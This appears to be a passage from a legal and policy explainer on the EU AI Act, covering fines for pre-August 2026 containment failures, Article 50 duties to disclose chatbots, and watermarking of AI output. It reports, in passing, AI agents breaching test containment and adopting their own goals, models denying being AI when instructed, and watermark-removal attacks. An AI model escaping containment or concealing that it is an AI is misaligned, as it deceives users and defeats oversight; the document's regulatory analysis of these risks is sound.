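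The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, supplied some evidence of negligence. Its brief on the Hugging Face breach, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concluded that the immediate lesson was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". OpenAI would find it hard to call such an accident unforeseeable. But the panel was not applying the AI Act, and it also saw a deeper problem in training methods that can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The breach is harder to blame on one lab's negligence if it came largely from a problem that nobody in the field knows how to solve.

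The companies' answers to the Commission's question about what they have changed since the summer could also provide evidence. A lab that introduced a cheap, well-known precaution in August will have to explain why it did not have it in July. But regulators should use this evidence with some care, because a lab that expects its improvements to count against it has a reason to delay them.

### Can the Commission fine conduct from before August 2026?

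The RubyGems incident took place in May 2026 and the Hugging Face breach by mid-July. Article 55 already bound OpenAI at both times, but Article 101 on fines did not yet apply.

The Commission could argue that a fine for July would not be unfairly retroactive. The duty existed, OpenAI knew about it, and the Act had provided for future fines since 2024. EU courts usually apply new rules of procedure immediately, even to earlier events. On this view, only the procedure for enforcing the year-old duty changed in August 2026.

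The labs have the stronger argument, because a fine is a penalty and not just a matter of procedure. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, and the EU courts have applied this principle to competition fines. In July 2026 the Act provided no fine for model providers.

The closest precedent only partly helps the Commission. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a cartel of pipe manufacturers, the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to apply stricter guidelines on fines to earlier conduct, because the companies could have foreseen the change. But the Commission already had the power to fine them, and the maximum fine did not change. An AI lab that read Article 113 in 2025 could have foreseen fines from August 2026, but none before then.

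If a breach began before 2 August and continued after it, the Commission could fine the provider for the later period. Suppose the lab from the earlier examples contained its tests badly from May to the end of September 2026, and one of its models broke into a company in July. The Commission could fine the lab for August and September and use the July break-in as evidence that the containment was inadequate. The fine should reflect two months of infringement rather than five. If the lab had instead fixed the problem on 25 July, the Commission could probably fine it only for late reporting.

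The Commission may find it easier to bring a case over late reporting. If the RubyGems incident was serious enough to report, OpenAI's duty to report it did not end in August, and the company still had not filed a report by 18 September. But the Commission would first have to prove that the incident led to serious harm, and OpenAI's account contradicts that.

The Commission can change how the labs run their tests without fining them. Under Article 93, it can request better containment to address a current risk, regardless of when the incident that revealed the risk occurred. However, it would have to evaluate the model before ordering risk mitigation.

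The October requests also gave the companies a new duty to answer correctly. Because the Commission asked about every breach of containment, the companies had to consider incidents they had never reported, including those from before August. A company could try to withhold some by arguing that Article 2(8) excludes the tests, but the Commission needs the facts to decide whether the exclusion applies. If a company intentionally or negligently left out an incident, the Commission could fine it for its answer in autumn 2026, even if the incident itself could never be fined.

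## Telling people they are dealing with an AI system

Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide chatbots, voice agents and similar AI systems have had to make sure people know that they are dealing with AI. The duty is in Article 50(1) of the AI Act, whose amended text Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces. Providers must build the notice into the design of any system "intended to interact directly with natural persons". They don't have to if the use of AI is obvious, or if the law authorises the system for fighting crime. (One passage of the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, an FAQ, wrongly places this duty in Article 50(2), which covers machine-readable marks.)

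This duty had no transition period, so a chatbot launched in 2023 had to comply on the same day as a new one. The duty falls on the system's provider, so in the earlier example the bank must tell its customers that they are talking to AI, and the lab must do the same for users of its own chatbot.

### Which systems need a notice

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the Transparency Guidelines introduced earlier, set four tests, and a system must meet all of them:

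- It must be an AI system. An out-of-office email or a chat window that follows fixed rules is not.
- It must be meant for a two-way exchange. A spam filter and a door that opens by facial recognition both fail this test.
- The exchange must be direct. If an employee uses AI to draft a reply, then properly reviews and sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee. It isn't enough that an employee could have stepped in.
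- There must be a person on the other side, so software that only exchanges data with other software is outside the rule.

The duty applies even when the AI system starts the conversation, and the Commission included AI agents that email strangers. *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025), a paper for the technology industry association CCIA, had proposed limiting the duty to systems that respond to a user's input and excluding exchanges that don't happen in real time. Those limits might have exempted such agents.

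### What counts as telling someone

Under Article 50(5), all notices required by Article 50 must be clear and distinguishable, be given no later than the first interaction or exposure, and meet applicable accessibility rules.

The Commission treats a disclosure as clear if people will notice and understand it, and as distinguishable if it stands apart from the information around it. A banner, an opening message or a spoken sentence can be enough. A clause in the terms and conditions is not enough by itself, although Barata Mir suggested it could be. An invisible watermark, the word "assistant", and a general statement that a website uses AI are also not enough. The statement "this system uses LLMs" fails because many people don't know what an LLM is.

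The notice has to appear at least once at the start of every session, because each person has their own first interaction. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier situations, such as conversations with children, advice on money or health, complaints handling, and apps to which people may become emotionally attached. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about it.

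Article 50(5) refers to existing EU accessibility rules, such as those for public bodies' websites, and adds none of its own. If those rules require a website to work with a screen reader, the screen reader must be able to read the AI notice too. If children may use the system, the notice must be clear enough for them to understand.

### Five examples

| System | Who must disclose | When | How |
|---|---|---|---|
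| A shop's chat window | The shop, if it had the chatbot made and runs it under its own name; the software company, if the shop uses that company's ready-made product | At the start of each chat, with reminders if the chatbot handles complaints | A banner or first message such as "You are chatting with an AI system" |
| A voice agent that phones customers | The company that offers the agent under its own name, which may be the caller or its software supplier | At the start of the call | A spoken sentence |
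| A companion app | The company behind the app | At the start of each session, periodically after that, and whenever the user asks | A visible label, and a truthful answer even during role play |
| A social media bot | Whoever made the bot, or had it made, and runs it under their own name | At the first exchange with each person | A label that people see in the conversation |
| An agent that emails strangers for its user | The company that provides the agent | In the first email to each person | A line at the top that identifies the sender as an AI agent and names the user |

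The shop's chat window is the simplest case if the shop is the provider. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that checked its own chat feature against Article 50(1). The feature already had an AI icon, an introductory message and a name that resembled a well-known chatbot's. The company took about two hours to do the check and document it.

Many small shops will rent a chatbot from a software company. That company must then build in the notice telling people they are dealing with an AI system, and the shop, as a deployer, has no duty of its own under Article 50(1). This could leave a gap if the shop hides the notice. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies further down the chain can leave out such labels. Under the Guidelines, a company that modifies a system and runs it under its own name becomes a provider, but their example of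 a modification is training the system on new data. It is less clear whether deleting one line of text would count as a modification.

For phone calls, the Commission recommends a spoken statement such as "This is an AI-powered assistant", with reminders in longer calls, especially after an interruption or when the agent changes role. A distinctive tone can help but isn't enough on its own.

People who download a companion app generally know that the companion is artificial, but a user who has become attached to it may later ask whether it is real. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how often models disclose that they are AI when someone asks them directly. Rates ranged from 8% to 92% across 17 text models and from 10% to 57% across six speech models. Instructions to always stay in character lowered the best performers' rates, and instructions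 never to disclose that they were AI cut them to between 3% and 27%.

A companion app may well include an instruction to stay in character, so its provider can't rely on the model to admit to being an AI. The provider needs to test the finished app, and may need a separate filter that recognises questions about identity. The test questions should be varied, because only 31% of the queries in the *RealityTest* dataset asked directly whether the other side was human or AI. Others asked for a video call, or asked whether the other person was married. The Commission's requirement to disclose when a user seems confused therefore matters at least as much as the requirement to answer a direct question.

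A social media bot comes under Article 50(1) if it can exchange messages with people. If it only publishes posts, it isn't interacting with anyone, though the rules on deepfakes and AI-written text may still apply. A label only on the bot's profile page would probably be too easy to miss, because many people will see just its replies in a thread. The rule is hard to enforce against the most harmful bots, because people who run fake personas to deceive voters usually hide who they are.

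The agent that emails strangers raises the hardest design question, because a provider can't always know in advance whom an agent will contact. When the provider doesn't know, the Commission wants the agent to disclose that it is AI wherever it is "reasonably likely" to interact with a person. The law firm William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* interpreted the draft guidelines as moving the threshold from certain to plausible contact.

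The Commission also wants the agent to say whom it is acting for. This is sensible, since the recipient of an email about a flat or a job needs to know who is asking. But Article 50(1) only requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with AI, so a provider could argue that the Guidelines go beyond the law. If the user reads the agent's draft and sends it personally, no notice is needed.

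Many agents still needed changes before August. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that 21 of 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, and that business platforms generally left disclosure to their customers. Leaving it to the customer complies with Article 50(1) only if the customer is the provider, for example because it builds its own agent on the platform. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes finding and notifying everyone an agent affects as a serious engineering and governance problem. Adding a disclosure to an email is easy, but it is harder to inform someone who later reads a web form that an agent filled in, or who approves a contract that two agents negotiated.

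### When is it obvious?

A provider can leave out the notice if the use of AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", taking the circumstances into account. Barata Mir objected that this exception is broad and needs elaboration, and that the standard shifts with technology and with people's knowledge of AI. A few years ago nobody would have mistaken a stilted chatbot for a person, but many people might mistake its more fluent successor for one. Companies have to decide before launch whether the exception applies, without knowing what an authority will accept.

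Eight months later, the Commission responded by borrowing the "average consumer" from EU consumer law and turning the exception into a two-step assessment. The provider first works out who is likely to use the system, including people outside the target audience. It then assesses how well informed and attentive an average member of that group would be. A robotic voice makes the use of AI more obvious, while a human profile picture makes it less obvious. The provider must be able to demonstrate the result, and the exception applies only where there is "almost no doubt left".

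In the Commission's examples, the exception covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers, an internal tool for trained staff, and computer-controlled characters in a single-player game if every player would recognise them as AI. It does not cover a helpdesk chatbot, a lifelike robotic pet or a realistic avatar in virtual reality. A provider can't rely on the exception if the general public can use the system, including children or people with cognitive disabilities who are less likely to recognise it as AI.

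This makes the test clearer mostly by denying the exception to consumer products. A court might disagree, because the Act describes a well-informed and observant person, while the Commission gives a lot of weight to people who are neither. A lab could also reasonably argue that nobody who opens its chatbot's website expects to talk to a human.

Most companies have little reason to dispute whether they need a notice, since it is one line of text and leaving it out can lead to a large fine. The rule's vagueness matters more to companies that expect disclosure to reduce their sales.

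### Police systems

Article 50(1) does not apply to AI systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, provided there are safeguards for other people's rights. For example, an AI agent could not talk to suspects undercover if it had to disclose that it was an AI. Authorities other than the police can also use the exception, and the law that authorises the system doesn't have to name it specifically.

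The exception does not cover systems that the public can use to report a crime. A police chatbot that takes reports of stolen bicycles must therefore disclose that it is AI, and so must a bank's automated fraud hotline. If the police use the same system for undercover work and ordinary enquiries, people making enquiries must be told that it is AI.

### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

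Article 50(3) separately requires anyone who deploys an emotion recognition system or a biometric categorisation system to inform the people exposed to it. Emotion recognition systems infer emotions or intentions from biometric data such as facial expressions or voice. Biometric categorisation systems use such data to assign people to categories, such as age groups.

Suppose a museum installs cameras that estimate the age group of everyone who enters an exhibition. The museum must tell visitors about the system, even if another company made the software. The Commission suggests a visible notice at each entrance to the room. The AI Act doesn't require the museum to explain why it is collecting the information, but data protection law does. The duty to inform visitors also applies if the museum records them first and analyses the footage later.

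The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, even if people are given notice. All other emotion recognition systems are high-risk, and the Commission expects the notice to complement the high-risk safeguards. These don't apply until December 2027, so for the first 16 months people will get the notice without the safeguards.

This rule also has a law-enforcement exception, which is somewhat easier to meet than the others in Article 50. The others require a law that explicitly authorises use without disclosure, while this one requires only that the general rules on police powers permit it.

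### Does disclosure reduce deception?

The Commission says Article 50(1) is meant to let people make informed decisions, avoid relying too much on AI and adjust their trust. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that a label has little effect on people who already know they are talking to a machine.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults each discuss a policy issue with a chatbot secretly instructed to persuade them. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, and a third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. The researchers measured support for the policy on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

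| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, although almost 98% of the people who saw it remembered it. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. The label repeated what nearly everyone already knew, so the experiment can't show how a label affects people who would otherwise think they were talking to a human.

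*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with personal advice. Its 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that was set up to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on their trust, how far they thought they were in the right, or their willingness to repair the relationship. A stronger warning, that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, lowered one measure of trust by a small amount (0.18 standard deviations) but didn't reliably change what they thought about the conflict.

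Disclosure had a much larger effect in *Machines vs. Humans*, an older field experiment on sales calls in which customers could easily mistake the caller for a person. The experiment randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to calls from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves as bots sold as much as proficient workers. Disclosure before the conversation reduced the purchase rate by more than 79.7%.

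The calls were highly structured and the experiment dates from 2019, so the effect may be smaller now that people are more used to AI. Customers with experience of AI reacted less strongly even then. How much the disclosure protected anyone is also debatable. The researchers attribute the drop to a prejudice against machines, since the bots were objectively competent, and some customers may have turned down an offer that would have suited them. But customers evidently cared whether the caller was a bot, and they could not act on that without being told.

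The experiment also showed a smaller loss when the disclosure came later in the call. Article 50(5) rules out that delay in the EU by requiring the notice no later than the first interaction. A company that phones customers therefore has a strong commercial reason to break the rule or give the notice unclearly.

Disclosure can also have mixed effects on purchases. Choi and colleagues' *When AI Disclosure Backfires* tested AI labels on summaries of customer reviews, not on chatbots, with 152,634 users of an Asian car sales platform. According to *Information Disclosure and AI*, which discusses the results, labeled summaries increased engagement early on but reduced later conversions, compared with the same summaries without a label.

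Article 50(1) is therefore likely to reduce deception about whether people are dealing with an AI, mainly on the phone, by email and on social media. In a survey for *RealityTest*, 62.6% of 503 British adults said they had been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, most often in customer service. That result weakens the argument that AI is now obvious to everyone, although nearly all of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants recognised it.

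The rule does much less against manipulation, which the Guidelines also list among the risks Article 50 is meant to reduce. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the law should also require persuasive chatbots to disclose their purpose, just as EU rules already require political advertisers to name sponsors. Their results support this, although they tested only one persuasive chatbot, and the effect might fade as people get used to the notices. The wording would also matter, since in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a warning and "Sponsored" labels on products did not seem to be enough to make people see a shopping chatbot's arguments as persuasion.

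### Catching undisclosed chatbots

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of Article 50 can complain to the authority that supervises the system. That is a national authority for the shop and the AI Office for the lab's own chatbot. Authorities can also act without a complaint.

An inspector can check a shop's chat window by opening it. Phone calls and emails leave less to inspect, and people who never realize they dealt with an AI system have no reason to complain. Complaints aren't automatically made public either, so it is hard to know how many people have complained about undisclosed chatbots since August. Authorities will probably learn more by calling companies and asking whether the speaker is human than by relying on complaints.

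## Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it as generated or altered by AI. People usually can't see or hear these marks. They matter most after a picture, recording or text has left the product that made it, because people who find it elsewhere don't see the notice on the chatbot's screen.

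The duty covers images, audio, video and text, and falls on the provider of the AI system. In the earlier example, the lab must mark its own chatbot's text and images, and the bank must mark the answers of the chatbot it built on the lab's model. The bank may rely on a watermark the lab put into the model, but under the European Commission's Transparency Guidelines it must still be able to show that the result complies. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) describes how this can go wrong when three competent suppliers each assume that one of the others is handling the marks, so none of them does it.

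### What needs no mark

The Guidelines limit the duty to content that people will see, hear or read. They leave out:

- source code, including the comments in it;
- single words, image captions and similarly short outputs;
- messages between machines that no person sees, and an AI agent's intermediate reasoning;
- working material inside a film, game or advertising production, although the finished output needs a mark.

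Article 50(2) also exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. The Commission's examples show roughly which systems qualify.

| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar, translating a text | Summarising a text, or rewriting it in a new style |
| Removing red-eye, dust spots or noise | Removing or adding a person so that the meaning changes |
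| Blurring a face | Replacing a face |
| Turning a black-and-white photo into colour | Changing someone's skin colour or body shape |
| Transcribing a conversation | Producing realistic speech in a particular person's voice |

The final Guidelines exempt both translations and blurred faces, although one row of Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a table that compares the law with the Guidelines, lists them as "not exempt". Exempting translations is slightly surprising, since the system writes every word of the new text, but the meaning stays the same.

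Many tools make both minor and substantial edits, and only the substantial ones need a mark. Marking everything might be simpler for a provider, but it would make the marks less informative, because a student's own essay would test as AI output if a program had corrected the spelling.

A few narrower cases get lighter treatment. A car's navigation system can rely on metadata alone if its output can't leave the car. Strictly technical output that stays inside a company may need no mark at all. A scene that a video game generates and immediately discards may also need no mark, if marking it isn't feasible and players know that AI made it. Systems that the law authorises for fighting crime are exempt, as they are under the chatbot rule.

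### Effective, reliable, robust and interoperable

The Act requires the marks and the tools that detect them to have four qualities, which the European Commission defines as follows:

- Effective: the provider's tools can detect its marks and so help people tell its AI output from other content.
- Reliable: detection is accurate under normal conditions, across the different kinds of content the system makes.
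- Robust: detection stays accurate after common alterations, such as compression, and under deliberate attack.
- Interoperable: marks and detectors from different providers work together.

These requirements apply only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Guidelines treat feasibility as objective, so a start-up can't argue that marking is infeasible because its own engineers don't know how to do it. But no provider has to use a method that exists only in an experimental paper. Providers also have to update their methods as the technology improves.

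Providers breach the rule if they mark content but don't give people who might come across it a way to check it. The result of the check must be readable by a person. The Commission reads the first-exposure deadline in Article 50(5) as the moment when someone decides to check a picture and opens the detection tool, since it can't sensibly mean the moment when someone scrolls past the picture. Deployers have a separate duty to label deepfakes visibly.

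### The deadline of 2 December 2026

A generative system that came onto the market after 2 August 2026 had to mark its output from the start. The Digital Omnibus added Article 111(4), which gave providers of older systems until 2 December to comply with Article 50(2), so an existing chatbot could keep producing unmarked pictures until then. Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reproduces the provision in Italian. Providers don't have to mark anything their systems made before 2 August.

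It is unclear how many providers met the December deadline. The Act doesn't require them to announce that they have started marking, so outsiders have to test each product. Some of the largest providers began years before the deadline. Google introduced its SynthID watermark for images in 2023 and later extended it to audio, video and text, and OpenAI has attached signed metadata to images from ChatGPT since early 2024. A provider that used only one of these techniques would usually have to add the other if it wanted to follow the Transparency Code.

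### Signed metadata

Provenance metadata travels inside a file, next to the picture or sound. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, and many products call it Content Credentials. Suppose the lab's image generator makes a picture of a flooded street:

1. The generator writes a short record that identifies the image as AI-made and usually includes the name of the tool.
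2. It computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and adds the hash to the record.
3. The lab signs the record with a private key. A certificate links that key to the lab, much as a certificate links a secure website to its owner.
4. The generator saves the signed record in the image file.
5. A person who receives the file opens it in a checking tool, which recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and displays the record.

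Anyone can run the final check with free software, without asking the lab. The check fails if someone has changed the image or the record. Editing programs that support the standard can add a new signed record that refers to the old one, so the file builds up a history.

The record is easy to lose, though. A screenshot copies the picture without its metadata, and a website that compresses uploads may discard the metadata too. The resulting file looks like any other, so missing metadata doesn't show that a picture is genuine. Even if the record survives, the signature proves only who signed it, so its contents may still be false.

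### Watermarks in images and sound

A watermark changes the content itself. In one common design, engineers train two neural networks together. The first encodes a short message in tiny changes spread across the image. The second learns to recover the message, even from cropped, resized or compressed copies. Training continues until the changes are nearly invisible and the second network reads most copies correctly. Other designs add the watermark while the AI model is generating the image, which avoids a separate step.

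Audio watermarks work in much the same way. The changes sit where louder sounds mask them, and they repeat throughout the recording so that a short clip still contains the message.

A good watermark can survive a screenshot or a conversion to another format, either of which would destroy metadata. It holds much less information than metadata, often only an identifier. Reading it normally requires the provider's own detector, because providers keep the details secret to make removal and forgery harder. Someone who could forge a provider's watermark could, for example, add it to a genuine photograph of police violence to make the photograph look AI-generated.

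### Watermarks in text

A text watermark has to work through the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes the best-known method. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing because the division changes at every step, but the finished text contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

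The detector needs the key and the text, though not the model. It reconstructs each division, counts the green tokens and calculates how surprising the count is. If T is the number of tokens, g the number of green ones and γ the share that would be green by chance, the usual measure is the z-score:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation. For simplicity, this example counts whole words instead of tokens and assumes that 25% would be green by chance. A passage of 200 words would then contain 50 green words on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector finds 90, the z-score is 40 / 6.1, or about 6.5. A passage of 20 words would contain 5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. If the detector finds 9,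 the z-score is 4 / 1.9, or about 2.1.

| | 200 words | 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Green words expected by chance | 50 | 5 |
| Green words found | 90 | 9 |
| Share of green words found | 45% | 45% |
| z-score | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| Chance that unmarked text has at least this many | Less than 1 in a billion | About 1 in 24 |

In both passages, 45% of the words are green, so the watermark is equally strong, but only the longer passage gives usable evidence. If a website checked 24,000 short comments written by people and flagged every comment with at least 9 green words out of 20, it would wrongly flag about 1,000.

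Raising the threshold doesn't make detection reliable for short texts. In a 20-word passage, the detector would have to require 15 green words to wrongly flag fewer than one unmarked passage in 100,000. If the watermark makes 45% of words green on average, the detector would then catch fewer than 1% of marked passages. With 200-word passages and the same limit on false alarms, it would catch about 95%.

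Editing weakens the evidence even in longer texts. If someone rewrites half of the 200 words, the untouched half contains about 45 green words and the rewritten half contains about 25, the number expected by chance. The total of 70 gives a z-score of 3.3, which unmarked text would reach about once in a thousand passages. That might justify a closer look, but it is poor grounds for accusing a student of cheating.

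The subject also affects how much room there is for a watermark, because a model has hardly any choice of words when asked for the capital of France and much more when writing a poem or an essay.

### Fingerprints and logs

A provider can also leave the content unchanged and keep a record of it. With fingerprinting, the provider computes a compact description of each image or recording and stores it in a database. Unlike the hash in C2PA, this fingerprint is designed to stay similar when the file changes slightly. When someone submits a file, the provider computes its fingerprint and looks for a close match. With logging, the provider stores the output itself, or enough of it to search for a passage later.

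Nobody can strip these records from a file, because they are kept in a separate database. But only someone with access to that database can check them, and a heavily changed copy may no longer match. A log of everything people have asked a chatbot to write is also a serious privacy risk. The Guidelines say that providers should not process information about who created the content in order to mark it, and should delete other personal data once it is no longer needed for detection.

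| Technique | What it survives | What defeats it | Who can check it | Role in the Transparency Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Copying the file intact | Screenshots and software that discards metadata | Anyone with a compatible tool | Required where the format can hold it |
| Image or audio watermark | Many crops, conversions and screenshots | Heavy changes and some deliberate attacks | Usually anyone with access to the provider's detector | Required |
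| Text watermark | Copying and light editing of longer texts | Rewriting; short texts hold too little evidence | Possibly only verified experts | Required above 200 tokens |
| Fingerprint or log | Loss of all marks in the file | Large changes or a missing database entry | The provider, or people it gives access | Optional |

### What the Transparency Code requires

Section 1 of the Transparency Code turns Article 50(2) into commitments for providers. The Commission judged the Code adequate on 8 July 2026 and the AI Board agreed the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). A provider that signs Section 1 has to accept all of its commitments.

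The Guidelines allow providers to use one technique if it meets the legal standard by itself. The Code is based on the view that no single technique currently does, so for most content signatories have to combine digitally signed, time-stamped metadata with an imperceptible watermark. The Code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news media, says only C2PA meets its criteria.

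Each layer is a backup for the others. If the picture of the flooded street keeps its metadata, a journalist can see who signed it. If a social network removes the metadata, the watermark may still identify the picture as AI-made, so the journalist will know less about its history but still have reason to be wary of it.

The rules for text depend on its format. Text in a container such as a PDF or Word file needs both metadata and a watermark, because the file can hold metadata. "Free-form" text, such as a chatbot's reply, needs only a watermark. According to Orrick's account of the Code's definitions, HTML files count as containers, but text shown on a website counts as free-form. A provider whose system writes whole web pages will have to work out which rule applies.

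Free-form text of more than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, needs a watermark, even though detection is less reliable than for images. Law firms disagree about shorter text. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) and Orrick say the Code requires no watermark, while Gleiss Lutz says it requires one but relaxes the reliability standard. Freshfields and Orrick are probably right, because the Code's glossary, which Orrick cites, describes such text as impossible to watermark with current technology.

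Most replies from the bank's chatbot will be shorter than that, so under the Code they can go without any machine-readable mark. The Act has no minimum length, though the Guidelines exclude single words and captions. Texts of, say, 50 to 150 tokens are therefore covered by the Act but exempt from the Code's marking requirement, and a provider that leaves them unmarked can rely only on the Act's "technically feasible" qualification.

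Fingerprinting and logging are optional and can't replace the required layers. The December 2025 draft had required them "where necessary". When signatories' systems transform someone else's file, they must keep the existing metadata as far as feasible. Signatories must forbid users from removing marks in their terms of use, and they may not market tools for bypassing the marks.

Metadata on AI-generated content can reveal personal information. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, objected that the metadata measure in the March 2026 draft of the Code ignored privacy, unlike the measures on watermarks and fingerprints (WITNESS, 2026). The final text asks signatories to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the richer metadata it encourages. If such information is strictly necessary or a user asks to include it, EU data protection law applies, and the Code encourages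 providers to store it separately.

### Free detectors that work together

A signatory can offer its detector as a public specification that others can build on, as software to download, or as an online service. The service must run in the EU or on the user's own machine. Detection is normally free, but a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee if detection is expensive to run and one user makes an unusual number of requests. Authorities, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society organisations always get free, unlimited access.

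The result has to show whether it comes from metadata, a watermark or something else. This matters because a valid signature is much stronger evidence than a borderline text score. PLMJ notes that, under the Code, people can also export a result with a digital signature and a timestamp, which could help a newspaper or court show later what a check found.

For free-form text, signatories may restrict detection to verified experts, such as authorities, researchers and journalists, until more reliable methods appear. A teacher who suspects that an essay is AI-generated might not qualify. This is in tension with the Guidelines, under which providers must make detection available to the people who may be exposed to the content. But there are good reasons for the restriction. A teacher might treat a weak result, such as a z-score of 2.1, as proof, and anyone trying to disguise AI text could use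 an open detector to check whether the watermark remained.

Today, someone with an unmarked-looking image may have to try one provider's detector after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this for watermarks, in one of four ways:

- a standard interface that sends each query to the right detector;
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that identifies which detector to use;
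- a shared detector that a group of signatories runs;
- another method that works comparably well.

The signpost is a weaker version of a rule in the March 2026 draft, which would have required a publicly readable watermark in all images, audio and video. Until February, fact-checkers may still have to visit a dozen websites to check content for marks, even if providers comply with the Code.

Software for detecting AI-generated content from style or visual artefacts, rather than from a mark, remains optional. Slaughter and May (2026) report that the Code treats this "forensic" detection as too immature to meet the Act's standard.

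### How well marks survive

Tests from 2025 suggest that watermarks withstand ordinary handling much better than determined attacks. In *UnMarker* (2025), computer scientists Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner attacked several image watermarks without access to the providers' detectors, and even the most resilient was then detectable in only 43% of images. Shamshad and colleagues (2025), who won a watermark-removal contest at the NeurIPS 2024 machine learning conference, removed the marks from 95.7% of the contest images with little loss of quality.

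Audio watermarks did no better. *How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (Wen et al., 2025) tested nine of them against 22 types of distortion and attack, and none survived every type.

These results are a problem for catching propagandists and fraudsters, who have a reason to remove marks. They matter less for the much larger number of people who share a picture without trying to hide its origin. The tests predate the Code, so the marks that providers introduced for December 2026 may be more robust.

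A more everyday problem with metadata is that social media platforms may remove it or not show it to viewers. In October 2025 The Washington Post made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches Content Credentials, and uploaded it to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real. The same month, the publication Indicator reported that five platforms had correctly labelled only about 30% of its 516 AI-made test posts. Neither test shows exactly how often metadata was lost, because a platform can keep it without displaying anything, but viewers are uninformed either way.

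The Act does little to change this. A platform that only distributes other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer, so the Guidelines only "strongly encourage" it to preserve marks. The Digital Services Act does require the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks such as disinformation, and reading the marks could help them do so. Slaughter and May ask who would be liable if a bad actor removed a robust mark from a deepfake and spread it widely, which the Code doesn't settle. A provider that used a sound method would have a good defence, so the victim would have to pursue the person who made the deepfake, who may be impossible to find.

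### Models that anyone can download

All the techniques so far work best when the provider runs the model on its own servers. If the provider publishes the model's weights, users can run the model on their own computers and leave out any software that adds metadata or a watermark after generation. A fingerprint database also misses any output the provider never receives.

The alternative is to train the watermark into the model, so that its output carries the mark whatever software runs it. This is harder to avoid, but users can train an open-weight model further, and the watermark may fade as the weights change. The approach works better for images than for text, where the usual method influences how each token is chosen and so depends on the software that runs the model.

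Article 50 applies to AI systems, including those released under an open-source licence, but the Guidelines confirm that it doesn't cover a model published alone. A company that builds an image app on a downloaded model is a provider and has to mark the app's output, which it can easily do on its own servers. If someone runs the same model at home to make fake pictures of a neighbour, probably nobody has a duty to mark them, because the lab published only a model and the home user is unlikely to count as a provider.

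To narrow this gap, the first draft of the Code set firm duties for model providers that signed it. The final version only encourages them to build in marks, which would help companies that build on their models. Slaughter and May point out that this fits the Act better, since Article 50 applies only to systems. According to the Commission's Guidelines, marking at model level may, where appropriate, form part of the systemic risk measures that Article 55 requires for the most capable models. That could matter for a powerful open-weight model, but it wouldn't cover the many smaller image generators that can make convincing fakes.

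### Does the law demand more than the technology can do?

Critics can draw much of their case from the Code itself, which acknowledges that no single technique has all four qualities. IPTC goes further, saying that no technical solution currently has them all. There are also no widely accepted benchmarks (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*), so providers will at first rely on their own tests. A provider could choose easy tests and report that its watermark is robust. For short texts, the arithmetic above rules out reliable detection, however much a provider spends.

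Article 50(2) requires marking methods to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible, and the Code applies this standard fairly generously. Signatories undertake to strive for the best possible balance among the four qualities. According to Orrick, the Code's robustness measure doesn't apply where the Code requires only one layer of marking, so a signatory isn't in breach if its text watermark disappears when the text is rewritten.

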